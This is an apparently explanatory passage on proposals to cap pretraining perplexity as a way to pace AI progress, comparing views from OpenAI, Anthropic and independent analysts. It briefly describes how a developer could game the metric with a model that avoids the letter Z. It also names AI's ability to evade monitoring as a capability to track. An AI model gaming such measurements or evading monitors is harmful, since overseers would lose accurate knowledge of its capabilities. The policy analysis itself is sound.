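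Pachocki argues that an AI model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a huge body of text, and that other methods mostly put that intelligence to use. On this view, a limit on perplexity would apply to the source of the capability. Pachocki also wants a measure that can be compared across developers, and published OpenAI's figures even though they might help competitors. A METR staff member quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) saw another advantage, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which a limit on computing power alone would miss. The thresholds in the EU's and California's laws have this weakness.

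Kaplan welcomed the figures, published Anthropic's own, and agreed that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. But Kaplan gave three reasons against relying on loss as a limit. First, loss doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Second, developers could shift the loss by changing how they train a model or format the test. Third, a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

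Pachocki had already named some of these problems. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four that Pachocki raised, including progress outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing companies. Kaplan's first objection is decisive against a limit on loss alone, but weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which was for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements".

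How much a limit on perplexity would slow progress depends on how quickly models improve without better pretraining. Ivanov estimated this for open-weight reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Among models whose base models had the same perplexity, scores rose 52% as fast as among the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading companies, a limit would slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov doubts that the figure would apply to them, particularly if they had no other way to improve their models and put all their resources into post-training.

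Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone might be enough to turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher. They add that a limit would create an overhang, since companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. Progress could then catch up very quickly if the limit were lifted or somebody stole the methods. They also describe how a company could cheat by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its measured perplexity is infinite. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal if a reasonable third party enforces it, because it would gain some time and create a standard that others could improve. A third party could also give every company the same test text, which would solve the problem that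 OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code.

Kaplan instead suggests tracking a combination of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan also raised the idea of outside evaluators working inside the companies. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) likewise thinks that AI's share of the work of building new models deserves as much attention as the usual performance measures.

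Perplexity falls short of ARC Evals' principle because it describes a plain model. Anthropic's index comes closer because it reflects the developer's reinforcement learning, but it still scores the model as the developer finished it. Neither number would change if an outsider wrote a better scaffold, as Huang and Yang did, or if a thief fine-tuned the weights. A limit on either number would need a margin for what people could still add, and so far neither company has proposed one.
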